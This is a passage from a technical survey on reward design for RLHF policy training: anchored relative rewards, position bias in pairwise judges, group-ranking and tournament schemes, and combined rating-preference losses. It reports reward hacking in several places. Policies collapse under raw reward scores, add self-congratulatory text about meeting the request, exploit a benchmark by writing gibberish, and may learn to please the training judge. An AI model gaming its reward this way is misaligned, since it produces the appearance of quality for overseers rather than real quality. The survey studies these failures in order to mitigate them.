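Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets, covering dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts and safety. They then used two outside reward models to compare the results with those of ordinary PPO. Both models ranked the contrastive version's answers higher more often than not, but by different margins: UltraRM did so in 54, 74 and 52 percent of cases on the three datasets, and PairRM in 77, 76 and 76 percent. The number of baseline answers also mattered, since a single sampled answer is a noisy estimate of what the initial policy can do. On dialogue, UltraRM's figure was 49 percent with one baseline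 answer and 54 percent with five.

### Rewarding the chance of beating the anchor

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the difference in scores through the function $\sigma$:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The anchor $y_{\text{ref}}$ is again an answer from the initial policy. The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward is the predicted chance that the new answer beats the anchor, which is why Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward. The reward model gives each answer an absolute score separately, and the formula compares the two scores. The reward is therefore relative, meaning that it depends on another answer, even though the reward model is not a pairwise judge, which would take both answers as input at once.

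The function $\sigma$ flattens near 0 and 1, which is called *saturation*. Fu and colleagues want this effect because, they argue, very high scores from a reward model are the least trustworthy, so the policy should gain little from pushing them higher. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and measured its length-controlled win rate against the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2.0. After one pass through the data, the win rate was 70.8 percent with Preference as Reward and 0.1 percent with the raw scores, which had led to severe reward hacking.

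That gap is due more to how badly the raw scores failed than to the anchor. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, without an anchor, gave 67.0 percent. A stronger penalty for moving away from the initial policy also reduced the hacking. In further tests, the method helped less under GRPO and made little difference for Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse with raw scores. Fu and colleagues add that the method improves the best checkpoint in a run only slightly. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

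Pairwise-RL, from ByteDance, uses a judge that does read both answers. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained a language model on 261,760 human comparisons to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. The reward for answer $y$ with anchor $y^{*}$ is

$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_{\text{yes}}(y, y^{*}) + P_{\text{no}}(y^{*}, y)\big]$$

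Here $P_{\text{yes}}(y,y^{*})$ is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when it reads $y$ first and is asked whether $y$ is better than $y^{*}$. The second term reverses the order, so "no" means that $y$ is better.

Xu and colleagues use a model-generated answer as the anchor, though they call it the "ground truth". They sample several answers from the initial policy and keep the one that gets the highest score from a separate reward model, which scores answers individually. Unusually, the method uses absolute scores to choose the anchor and comparisons with the anchor to produce the reward.

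On an in-house 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL raised the overall score on internal tests from 50.9 with standard PPO to 52.3. It also did better on six of eight public benchmarks. The largest gain was four points, on the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, and the largest loss was 1.5 points, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The gains are modest, and the anchor may not account for all of them, because the judge changed too. In tests on a smaller model, the pairwise judge predicted 69.5 percent of in-house preferences correctly, compared with 65.8 percent for a judge of single answers.

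The anchor also complicates PPO's value model, which must predict the chance of beating an answer that isn't in the policy's input. Xu and colleagues tried the value model with and without the anchor as input. Including it gave better results on five of six skills, even though the value model had information that the policy lacked. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no value model.

### Weak, middling and strong anchors

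Suppose a reward model gives the four answers about the sky, A, B, C and D, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows each answer's chance of beating a weak anchor with a reward of −3, a middling one with 1.5 and a strong one with 6. The numbers in brackets are the advantages GRPO computes from those chances.

| Answer | Weak anchor | Middling anchor | Strong anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 (+0.92) | 0.82 (+1.32) | 0.047 (+1.64) |
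| B | 0.993 (+0.68) | 0.62 (+0.51) | 0.018 (−0.04) |
| C | 0.982 (+0.04) | 0.38 (−0.51) | 0.007 (−0.68) |
| D | 0.953 (−1.64) | 0.18 (−1.32) | 0.002 (−0.92) |

All three anchors rank the answers in the same order, but the gaps between the rewards differ greatly. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24 with the middling anchor and 0.018 with either of the others. Subtracting scores, as Shen and colleagues do, would avoid this because A would lead B by one point whatever the anchor.

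Xu and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, see an advantage in saturation. The reward barely changes when the policy easily beats the anchor, so training concentrates on prompts where the two are close. This argument makes sense for PPO, but the reward also barely changes when the policy is far behind a strong anchor, and the policy still has a lot to learn on those prompts.

Saturation has a different effect with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the update as large with the weak anchor as with the middling one. This removes most of the protection and magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge overestimates D's chance against the weak anchor by 0.04, D moves from last place to third, almost level with B. The same error with the middling anchor would hardly matter. The choice of anchor also changes the shape of the advantages, with the weak anchor mainly discouraging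 D and the strong one mainly encouraging A.

If the judge outputs only the winner, scores against the weak and strong anchors saturate completely. All four answers beat the weak anchor and lose to the strong one, so GRPO's advantages are zero in both cases. The middling anchor at least separates A and B from C and D.

The best direct evidence on this kind of saturation comes from evaluating finished models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 language models in turn as the anchor for ranking the rest on 750 prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs of models. The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors, and middling ones made the best. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every rival on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons could not be used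 to tell which rival was better. Two rivals got different results against the anchor in 45 percent of comparisons when the anchor was o3, and in 61 percent when it was the smaller o3-mini.

Because the policy changes during training, the fixed anchor that is best at the start may not be the best later. Xu and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by varying how they picked the anchor from the initial policy's answers.

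| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 answers | 40.1 |
| A single answer | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors helped up to a point. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence for middling anchors, since an answer that is strong for the initial policy may become middling as the policy improves. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 30 candidates to errors in the reward model that picks the anchor, because with more candidates, the top score is more likely to be the result of an error. Neighbouring settings differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the exact position of the peak means little.

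Using the worst of five answers as the reference worked better than using a single sampled answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency. The worst of five is reliably poor, but a single sample is good on some prompts and poor on others, so a 70 percent chance of beating it means something different on each prompt.

With several anchors, the reward depends less on any one of them being at the right level. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) samples eight anchors per prompt from a fixed reference policy and gives an answer a reward of 0.1 for each anchor it beats. An answer can therefore earn nine different rewards, instead of the two possible with a single anchor. Counting wins also avoids relying on the judge's probabilities. A judge that writes out its reasoning before naming a winner often gives that winner a probability close to 1, even if the answers are close in quality.

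Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, using judges of the same size trained on one set of human preferences. The table shows win rates in percent for policies that reason before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a standard reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Probability of beating one anchor | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Number of wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 |

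The single anchor was the current policy's own most likely answer, so the last two rows differ in both the source and the number of anchors. Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison with a smaller judge in which they varied only the number. Adding anchors improved performance, with most of the gain reached by 8 or 16 anchors, but at 256 performance levelled off or fell slightly.

### Drawing the anchor from the current group

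A policy that improves will eventually outgrow a fixed anchor. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, ran into this problem while training models for creative writing at Alibaba. They first considered using a good answer from an earlier group as the anchor, but it soon became too weak. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), instead picks one answer at random from the current group. The judge reads each answer alongside the anchor and gives both a score from 0 to 10. The advantage is then

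$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{anchor}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S_i$ and $S_{\text{anchor}}$ are the two scores. The judge produces numbers, but the algorithm keeps only which is larger and counts a tie as a loss. It doesn't subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation. *Open Rubric System* (2026), a later project, borrows the random anchor to keep down the number of judgments.

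The cost is noise. If the judge always ranks the four answers about the sky A, B, C, D, the advantages depend heavily on the draw:

| Anchor drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Average** | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The averages are in the right order, but each update uses only one row. If A is drawn, the algorithm discourages all four answers, including the best.

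BRPO therefore discards a group if its advantages are too one-sided, meaning that the absolute value of their sum exceeds 0.6 times the group's size. In the example this removes only the first row, and the averages of the rest are +1, +0.33, −0.33 and −1. In a group of 16 with a consistent judge and no ties, the rule discards the group whenever the anchor is one of the best four answers or the worst three. In effect, the filter keeps only groups with a middling anchor, but it would discard 7 groups in 16 after the policy has already written the answers.

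*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) supports drawing the reference at random. It proves that comparing an answer with other samples from the current policy gives, on average, the answer's true win rate against that policy. One random sample is enough, although averaging over more reduces the noise. The theorem applies only approximately to BRPO, because BRPO counts ties as losses and discards some random draws.

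Wang and colleagues object that anchors from the current policy improve as the policy does, so the reward for an unchanged answer can fall. Their proof includes a term for the effect of each update on the anchors. Algorithms like GRPO leave that term out because they treat rewards as fixed during an update, and Yu's analysis does the same. The anchors still change between updates, but this also stops them from becoming too weak. Wang and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed only the source of the anchors, so the disagreement remains open.

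Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with GRPO using a standard reward model. They trained from both Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no prior fine-tuning, and an in-house model that already followed instructions.

| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Standard reward, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house model | Standard reward, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
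| In-house model | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The standard reward gives higher scores on the public benchmark, WritingBench, while BRPO gives higher scores on the in-house test. Jia and colleagues discount the score of 8.87 because that model had started to write gibberish, which WritingBench did not penalise. The in-house scores come from a reward model the team trained on human preferences for the same test prompts. Human evaluators compared the two versions of the in-house model on 166 prompts. They preferred BRPO's answer 28 times and the other answer 18 times, and called the rest ties, so the difference could be due to chance.

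The difference in style is clearer. Models trained on standard rewards learned to add passages explaining how well they had met the user's request. Training Qwen3-32B-Base with BRPO instead of GRPO reduced this text by 86 percent and made answers 31 percent shorter overall.

On a test of cultural and creative writing, the pairwise judge, which had much less training data, predicted 57.5 percent of human preferences correctly, and the standard reward model predicted 64.7 percent. A more accurate judge therefore cannot explain these results. But Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the algorithm together, so the benefit could come from the written critiques, the random anchor or simply the limit of ±1 on the reward.

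### Position bias

A judge that reads two answers may favour one because of where it appears. This *position bias* is often large. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test where three language models judged 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25 percent of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44 percent and Llama 3 8B on 76 percent. Specialised judges can have the same problem. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order of the answers moved the reward model RRM-7B's score on an instruction-following benchmark by 46 points.

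The direction of the bias also varies between judges. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first answer about 60 percent of the time, while their own judge initially favoured the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) examines cases where a judge chose the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer 794 times and the first once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, at 68 and 38. A developer therefore cannot apply one standard correction to every judge.

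In the Bradley–Terry model, position bias can be written as a bonus $h$ for the answer that comes first. If a new answer always comes before the anchor, its chance of winning is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{*}) + h\big)$$

This has the same effect as lowering the anchor's reward by $h$. With a fixed order, a well-chosen middling anchor can therefore act as a weak one, or as a strong one if the judge favours the second position.

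The usual remedy is to judge both orders and average the results, as Pairwise-RL does. Suppose the bonus for coming first is 2 and the new answer is exactly as good as the anchor. Its chance of winning is 0.88 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second, which average to the correct 0.5. When the answers differ in quality, averaging still removes the favouritism but leaves the judge less sensitive to the difference. An answer one point better than the anchor should win with probability 0.73, but its two chances are 0.95 and 0.27, which average to 0.61.

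It is therefore better to reduce the bias in the judge as well. Xu and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and added a penalty for inconsistent probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_{\text{yes}}(y,y^{*}) - P_{\text{no}}(y^{*},y)\big)^2\Big]$$

After this training, the judge's accuracy on in-house preferences was 68.3 percent in one order and 68.4 percent in the other, and averaging over both orders raised it to 69.5 percent. On a second dataset, the accuracies were 74.4 and 70.5 percent, and averaging did not raise accuracy above 74.4 percent.

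Judging both orders doubles the number of judgments. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the order at random for each comparison. Yu proves that if the order is independent of the answers, a simple position bias, in which the judge sometimes just picks the first answer, adds noise but doesn't change the average update. Much of that noise averages out with eight anchors, but with one anchor and a win-or-loss reward, a single unlucky order can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage.

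Middling anchors make position bias harder to avoid. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Middling anchors best separate the answers in a group, but they also produce many of these close pairs, which give the judge the most opportunities to decide by position.

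## Ranking a whole group of answers

GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to every prompt, so a developer can do without an anchor and have the judge compare those answers with each other. If the judge compares every pair in a group of $G$ answers, the *win rate* of answer $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ beats answer $j$, 0 if it loses, and ½ if the judge declares a tie. The four answers about the sky have win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO computes the same advantages from these rates as from the win counts.

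Judging every pair in a group of $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Doubling the group size roughly quadruples this number, so several systems are designed to get a similar ranking from fewer comparisons.

### Even spacing

If the judge is consistent and never declares a tie, the win rates in a group of four are always 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however good or bad the answers are. Many systems impose this spacing directly. They sort the answers, number them from 0 (best) to $G-1$ (worst), and give the answer with rank $k_i$ the reward

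$$r_i = 1 - \frac{k_i}{G-1}$$

Some use a range from −1 to 1 instead, which makes no difference once GRPO has normalised the rewards.

Even spacing discards the size of quality differences. Suppose three answers are almost equally good and the fourth is terrible:

| Answer | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | +0.61 | +1.34 |
| B | 8.9 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
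| C | 8.8 | +0.54 | −0.45 |
| D | 2.0 | −1.73 | −1.34 |

Training on scores encourages all three good answers, while training on ranks discourages C, even though it is barely worse than A. GRPO already removes the overall size of the gaps when it divides by the standard deviation, but it keeps their proportions. Using ranks removes the proportions too.

Ranks also limit the advantage a single answer can get. In a group of 16, the top-ranked answer gets an advantage of 1.63, whereas with raw scores, an answer that scores far above 15 equal ones gets 3.87. This limit is useful if the high score is a mistake but harmful if the answer is exceptional.

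Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that discarding the size of score differences is a benefit, because a reward model trained on preferences is more reliable at judging which answer is better than how much better it is. Their method sorts the scores from an ordinary reward model and assigns evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2, so it uses ranks without making any comparisons. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with groups of eight answers. The method reached GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps, and its answers won most comparisons with GRPO's at the same training step.

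Some of that speed may come from larger updates. GRPO would normalise eight evenly spaced rewards to advantages between −1.53 and +1.53, so stretching the range to ±2 makes them 31 percent larger. Choi and colleagues show that their method produces larger gradients and moves the policy away from the reference policy faster.

### When scores stop separating the answers

The main argument for comparing answers is that scoring them one at a time becomes less reliable as the policy improves. According to *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the answers in a group become more alike, and a judge that scores them individually puts them all in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The judge's random errors don't shrink to match, so they increasingly determine which answer scores highest. The paper calls this *discriminative collapse*.

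Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, errors account for 20 percent of the variance in the scores. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.25 points, errors account for 80 percent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in both cases, so the update stays as large as before, but most of it is noise. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers to one training prompt many times and found that the errors were about as large as the differences between answers.

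Comparisons can also have this problem, because similar answers are harder to compare. Ranks spread these answers over the full range of rewards even if the judge is guessing. The argument works only if comparisons stay accurate for longer than scores do. The MENLO experiments give some support for this, since language models graded answers more accurately when they saw two together. Zhang and colleagues test it only indirectly, by training policies.

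The tasks include planning trips and writing research reports using search tools. The judge, Qwen3-Max, reads two complete attempts, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores both. It then scores them again in the opposite order, and the algorithm adds each attempt's two scores.

To avoid judging every pair, ArenaRL runs a seeded knockout tournament. The judge first compares the policy's most likely answer with each of the others in the group to get a rough order. The tournament then pairs the highest seed with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. If the pairings were random, the second-best of eight answers would have a 3 in 7 chance of meeting the best before the final. An answer's rank depends on the round it reaches, and average scores break ties. Eight answers need seven comparisons for the seeding and seven for the tournament.

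Zhang and colleagues compared five formats with groups of eight answers, starting from a Qwen3-8B-Base model they had fine-tuned on examples. The table shows how often the trained policies beat reference solutions from stronger models on 250 travel-planning tasks.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4 |
| Every answer against one anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
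| Swiss system (opponents with equal records) | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, no seeds | 14 | 30.2 |
| Single elimination with seeds | 14 | 32.5 |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded tournament came within half a point of judging every pair, with half as many comparisons.

With groups of 16, ArenaRL's win rate rose to 41.8 percent, while GRPO with absolute scores stayed at 16.4 percent, no better than before training. However, the judge read only the final answer when giving absolute scores, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls, so the 25-point gap reflects both the change in scoring method and the extra information. The writing tasks are probably a better guide because they involve no tools. The average score on three writing benchmarks was 72.2 before reinforcement learning, 73.6 with GRPO and 80.3 with ArenaRL. On the travel tasks, Qwen3-Max was also one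 of the two evaluators, although the evaluators' verdicts on the travel and research tasks matched human ones 73.9 percent of the time.

### Repeated tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several unseeded tournaments instead of one seeded one. In the simplest version, the algorithm shuffles eight answers and pairs them off. The winner of each pair gets a point and advances, until one answer is left. After several tournaments, the algorithm adds up each answer's points and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1. In another version, the judge picks the best two answers from each group of four.

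The points are not evenly spaced. One tournament gives the eight answers 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. With a consistent judge and many repeats, the averages approach 3, 1.43, 1, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14 and 0. The best answer leads the second by more than the second leads the last, even if the best two are almost equal in quality. This is a different fixed pattern, but it also doesn't reflect the true size of the gaps in quality.

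Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer research questions using web search. They used groups of eight answers, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They tried ten tournament designs, varying the number of repeats and the size of the matches. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
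| Best method with absolute scores | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over every pair | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best of ten tournament designs | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Average of the ten designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |

The best design is well ahead, but choosing the best of ten exaggerates the advantage. The average design beat the alternatives by only about a point after two passes. More repeats didn't reliably help. Among the designs with matches of two, the one with three repeats had the best result after one pass (52.3) and the worst after two (47.8). Each design was trained only once, so much of this variation could be chance.

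A different evaluator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ranked the policies from the first pass in much the same order. The best policy trained on absolute scores got 33.5, the one trained on every pair got 35.5, and four tournament versions got between 38.6 and 43.1, so the gains do not come only from optimizing for one judge. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark: 50.6 for the best absolute method, 51.7 for every pair, and 51.1 to 52.5 for the tournaments.

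### Judges that rank better than they score

Ranking-Based Reward Construction (RRC) was motivated by a puzzling result with generative reward models. Wang and colleagues trained a generative and a standard reward model on the same human preferences, both starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model was much more accurate at picking the better of two answers. But when they used its probability of preferring an answer to a single anchor as the reward, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was only 31.4 percent, compared with 30.5 percent for the standard model.

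Wang and colleagues blame the near-certain probabilities of judges that reason before giving a verdict. They also trained a generative model to judge single answers and found that 88 percent of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Such a model may judge well, but it gives many answers nearly the same reward.

RRC avoids the problem by counting wins. Besides the eight-anchor version, it has one in which the judge compares every pair in the group. Comparing every pair raised the win rate from 31.4 to 36.4 percent with the same 3-billion-parameter judge. Because this takes more queries, Wang and colleagues also gave the single-anchor method as many queries as RRC. Its win rate rose to 32.8 percent, which suggests most of the gain came from a wider range of opponents.

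With the 8-billion-parameter judge, comparing every pair led to a win rate of 38.7 percent, close to the 39.4 percent with eight anchors. Asking the judge eight times about each pair and taking the majority verdict raised the win rates to 40.0 and 41.3 percent, respectively.

Anchors, which are meant to save comparisons, do so only when the number of answers exceeds one plus twice the number of anchors. With eight answers and eight anchors, they require 64 comparisons, while judging every pair of answers requires only 28. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a shorter training run with anchors, 10.6 hours against 13.2, so the number of comparisons does not reliably predict running time.

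Wang and colleagues also say that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another, but this is doubtful when the answers compete only with each other. A consistent judge produces evenly spaced win counts, so the gaps can show how much better an answer is only when the judge is inconsistent about close pairs. Majority voting removes much of that inconsistency. Wins against anchors can reflect the size of a gap more directly, because a much better answer may beat several anchors that the worse one would lose to.

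### Reusing answers from earlier in training

Tournament methods discard their results after each update, but *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some of the old answers as a measuring scale. For each prompt, it stores a list of answers ranked by quality, starting with four from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt.

The judge reads the stored list and one new answer, then places the new answer below the worst, between two neighbours or above the best. If several new answers land in the same gap, the judge ranks them in one further call. This gives a complete ranking of the group, which the algorithm converts to evenly spaced rewards.

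The list of stored answers changes as the policy improves. The algorithm adds new answers that fall outside the list's current range. When at least three new answers fall in the same gap between stored answers, it also adds a middle one from that group. It drops stored answers that are no longer useful. Over four passes through the data, the average list grew from 4 answers to 7.5, mostly through additions at the top and in the middle.

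RankBuffer took about nine judge calls per group of eight answers, close to the eight that absolute scoring needs. But each call was longer because the judge also had to read the stored answers. In total, RankBuffer used 3.5 times as many judging tokens as absolute scoring with GRPO, and a little under half as many as judging every pair.

An ablation removed the second step, in which the judge separates answers in the same gap. The average score on four benchmarks fell from 57.3 to 54.3, compared with 53.1 for GRPO with absolute scores. Placing each answer on a scale of examples therefore gained about one point over absolute scoring, and separating the answers that would otherwise have tied gained three more.

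### Comparing the methods in one setup

The results above come from different policies, judges and tasks, so they can't show which ranking scheme is best. *RankBuffer* and *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) each compare most of the schemes under the same conditions. Both train Qwen3-8B with groups of eight answers and average the scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard v2, WritingBench and WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. *RankBuffer* uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and trains for 200 steps, while *MatrixReward* uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trains for 480 steps.

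MatrixReward also introduces a method in which the judge compares every pair of answers separately on each of three to five criteria. The algorithm gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ and that don't duplicate other criteria. It then gives higher rewards to answers that are closer to the best results in the group and farther from the worst.

| Reward | Average in *RankBuffer* | Judge tokens in *RankBuffer* (millions) | Average in *MatrixReward* |
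|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, GRPO | 53.1 | 25 | 54.8 |
| Absolute scores, DAPO (a modified GRPO) | 53.4 | 24 | 56.1 |
| Absolute scores turned into ranks (GOPO) | – | – | 53.5 |
| Every pair, ranked by win rate | 56.4 | 188 | 61.5 |
| Every pair, RRC | 57.7 | 201 | 61.8 |
| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 155 | 58.6 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.8 | 157 | 57.8 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 89 | – |
| MatrixReward | – | – | 63.0 |

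In *RankBuffer*, replacing GRPO's absolute scores with a plain ranking over every pair gained 3.3 points, and switching to the best scheme, RRC, gained another 1.3. About 70 percent of the total gain therefore came from the initial change from absolute scores to a ranking.

Even the remaining 1.3 points may not be due to a better scheme. RRC and the plain ranking both judge all 28 pairs and differ mainly in how they convert the results into rewards. Other results in the paper vary by similar amounts for no clear reason. Updating the stored list during training improved RankBuffer by 2.3 points when the list started with Nectar answers, but lowered the score by 1.2 when it started with the policy's own. The order of the schemes also changes between the two papers, since ArenaRL beats the plain ranking by about a point in *RankBuffer* but loses to it by about three in *MatrixReward*.

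The advantage over absolute scores is more stable. It also appeared when Shen and colleagues trained an older policy, Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO averaged 38.3 with absolute scores, while the four schemes they borrowed from earlier work averaged between 46.6 and 48.0.

Even spacing doesn't explain the advantage. GOPO spaces absolute scores evenly, yet it did slightly worse than GRPO in this comparison and 3.4 points worse with the older policy. In the most direct test, MatrixReward's algorithm averaged 57.9 with absolute scores on each criterion and 63.0 with comparisons. A version that asks about all the criteria in one call, which takes 28 calls per group instead of 112, still averaged 62.2.

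Comparing answers can also work less well than absolute scoring. *RankBuffer* includes a version of RRC with seven fixed anchors per prompt, which averaged only 51.6, below absolute scoring. The anchors were the Nectar answers, whereas Wang and colleagues had sampled theirs from a reference policy. This version probably failed because the policy's answers became better than the anchors. By the end of training, most of the best answers in RankBuffer's own lists were ones the policy had written after surpassing the original range.

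The size of the gain depends heavily on how the benchmark measures quality. The table shows how each benchmark score changes when a plain ranking over every pair replaces GRPO's absolute scores.

| Benchmark | Change in *RankBuffer* | Change in *MatrixReward* |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +9.1 | +19.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | −0.5 | +7.9 |
| WildBench | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| WritingBench | +3.4 | −0.4 |

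AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each answer with a reference answer. WritingBench scores answers one at a time, and WildBench can also score them this way. In *MatrixReward*, almost all of the gain is on the two benchmarks that use comparisons. Both papers also use the same model as training judge and evaluator, so the policy may have learned to win comparisons judged by that model.

Another possible explanation is that if absolute scores can't separate good answers during training, they may also miss real improvements in a benchmark. The RRC experiments offer some evidence that the improvements are real. Wang and colleagues used a separate evaluator to score WildBench answers one at a time, and comparing every pair raised the score from 49.8 with a standard reward model to 56.6.

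### What else the judging budget could buy

A supporter of absolute scores can object that these experiments fix the group size but let the amount of judging vary. Scoring takes one call per answer, so the 28 calls needed to compare every pair of eight answers could score 28 answers instead. In *RankBuffer*, judging every pair used 7.5 times as many tokens as GRPO's absolute scores, enough to score groups of about 60 answers.

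Larger groups can help a lot, since they give the policy more chances to find an unusually good answer. ArenaRL's win rate on travel planning was 20.8 percent with groups of two, 32.5 percent with eight and 41.8 percent with sixteen. Going from eight to sixteen raised the win rate more than switching from the worst tournament format to the best. But these results come from ranking rewards, and absolute scores might benefit less if the judge can't tell the extra answers apart.

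The money could also be spent on longer training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the first pass through the data took 11.5 hours on average with absolute scores, 67.8 hours with three tournaments per prompt and 88.6 hours with every pair. Even a single tournament took 59.7 hours, although it needed one fewer call per prompt than absolute scoring. Each tournament round can start only after the previous one finishes, and each call covers at least two long reports.

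At the average pace of the absolute methods, two passes would take about 21 hours. The best absolute method scored 50.7 after two passes. Judging every pair scored only 46.3 after more than four times as long. The best tournament design scored 52.3, but it took more than three times as long. When time is limited, absolute scoring looks much more competitive than the step-by-step comparison suggests.

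Using more compute for absolute scoring doesn't always help. *RankBuffer* also tested GDPO, which scores each criterion in a separate call and normalises the criteria separately. GDPO made 4.6 times as many calls as GRPO but got a lower average, 48.6 against 53.1. The objection is also weaker against tournaments and RankBuffer, because their compute grows roughly in proportion to group size. None of these papers gave absolute scoring equal compute by enlarging the group or averaging repeated scores, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of comparing would remain under equal compute.

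## Training one reward model on both ratings and preferences

Ranking a group of answers during policy training requires a judge to compare them at every step. A developer can instead train one reward model on both ratings and preferences before policy training begins, and the model then gives each answer a single score.

The most direct method adds the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{point}}$$

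The mixing coefficient $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model learns only from preferences, which leave the level of its rewards undetermined, and at 1 it learns only from ratings. Lee and colleagues also mixed two losses, but they computed both from the same numerical scores, whereas here each loss has its own labels.

Suppose annotators give answer A a 3 and answer B a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and always prefer A. The table shows the rewards that minimise the joint loss for this pair.

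| $\gamma$ | Reward for A | Reward for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undetermined | undetermined | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 3.72 | 1.28 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The preferences widen the gap between the two answers' rewards, while the ratings set their overall level. If both answers were rated 3 and annotators still preferred A, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would give A a reward of 3.34 and the other answer 2.66, so the model would distinguish two answers that the rating scale could not.

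The rating scale also affects how much influence each kind of label has, so setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 does not make them equally influential. Stretching the scale from 0–4 to 0–10 multiplies the squared errors by 6.25, even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed. When the model has a single output, the squared-error loss also pushes the gap between two responses' scores towards the gap in their ratings, while the Bradley–Terry loss pushes it wider. Developers can avoid this conflict by training on one kind of label after the other, or by giving the model separate outputs.

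### Ratings first, preferences afterwards

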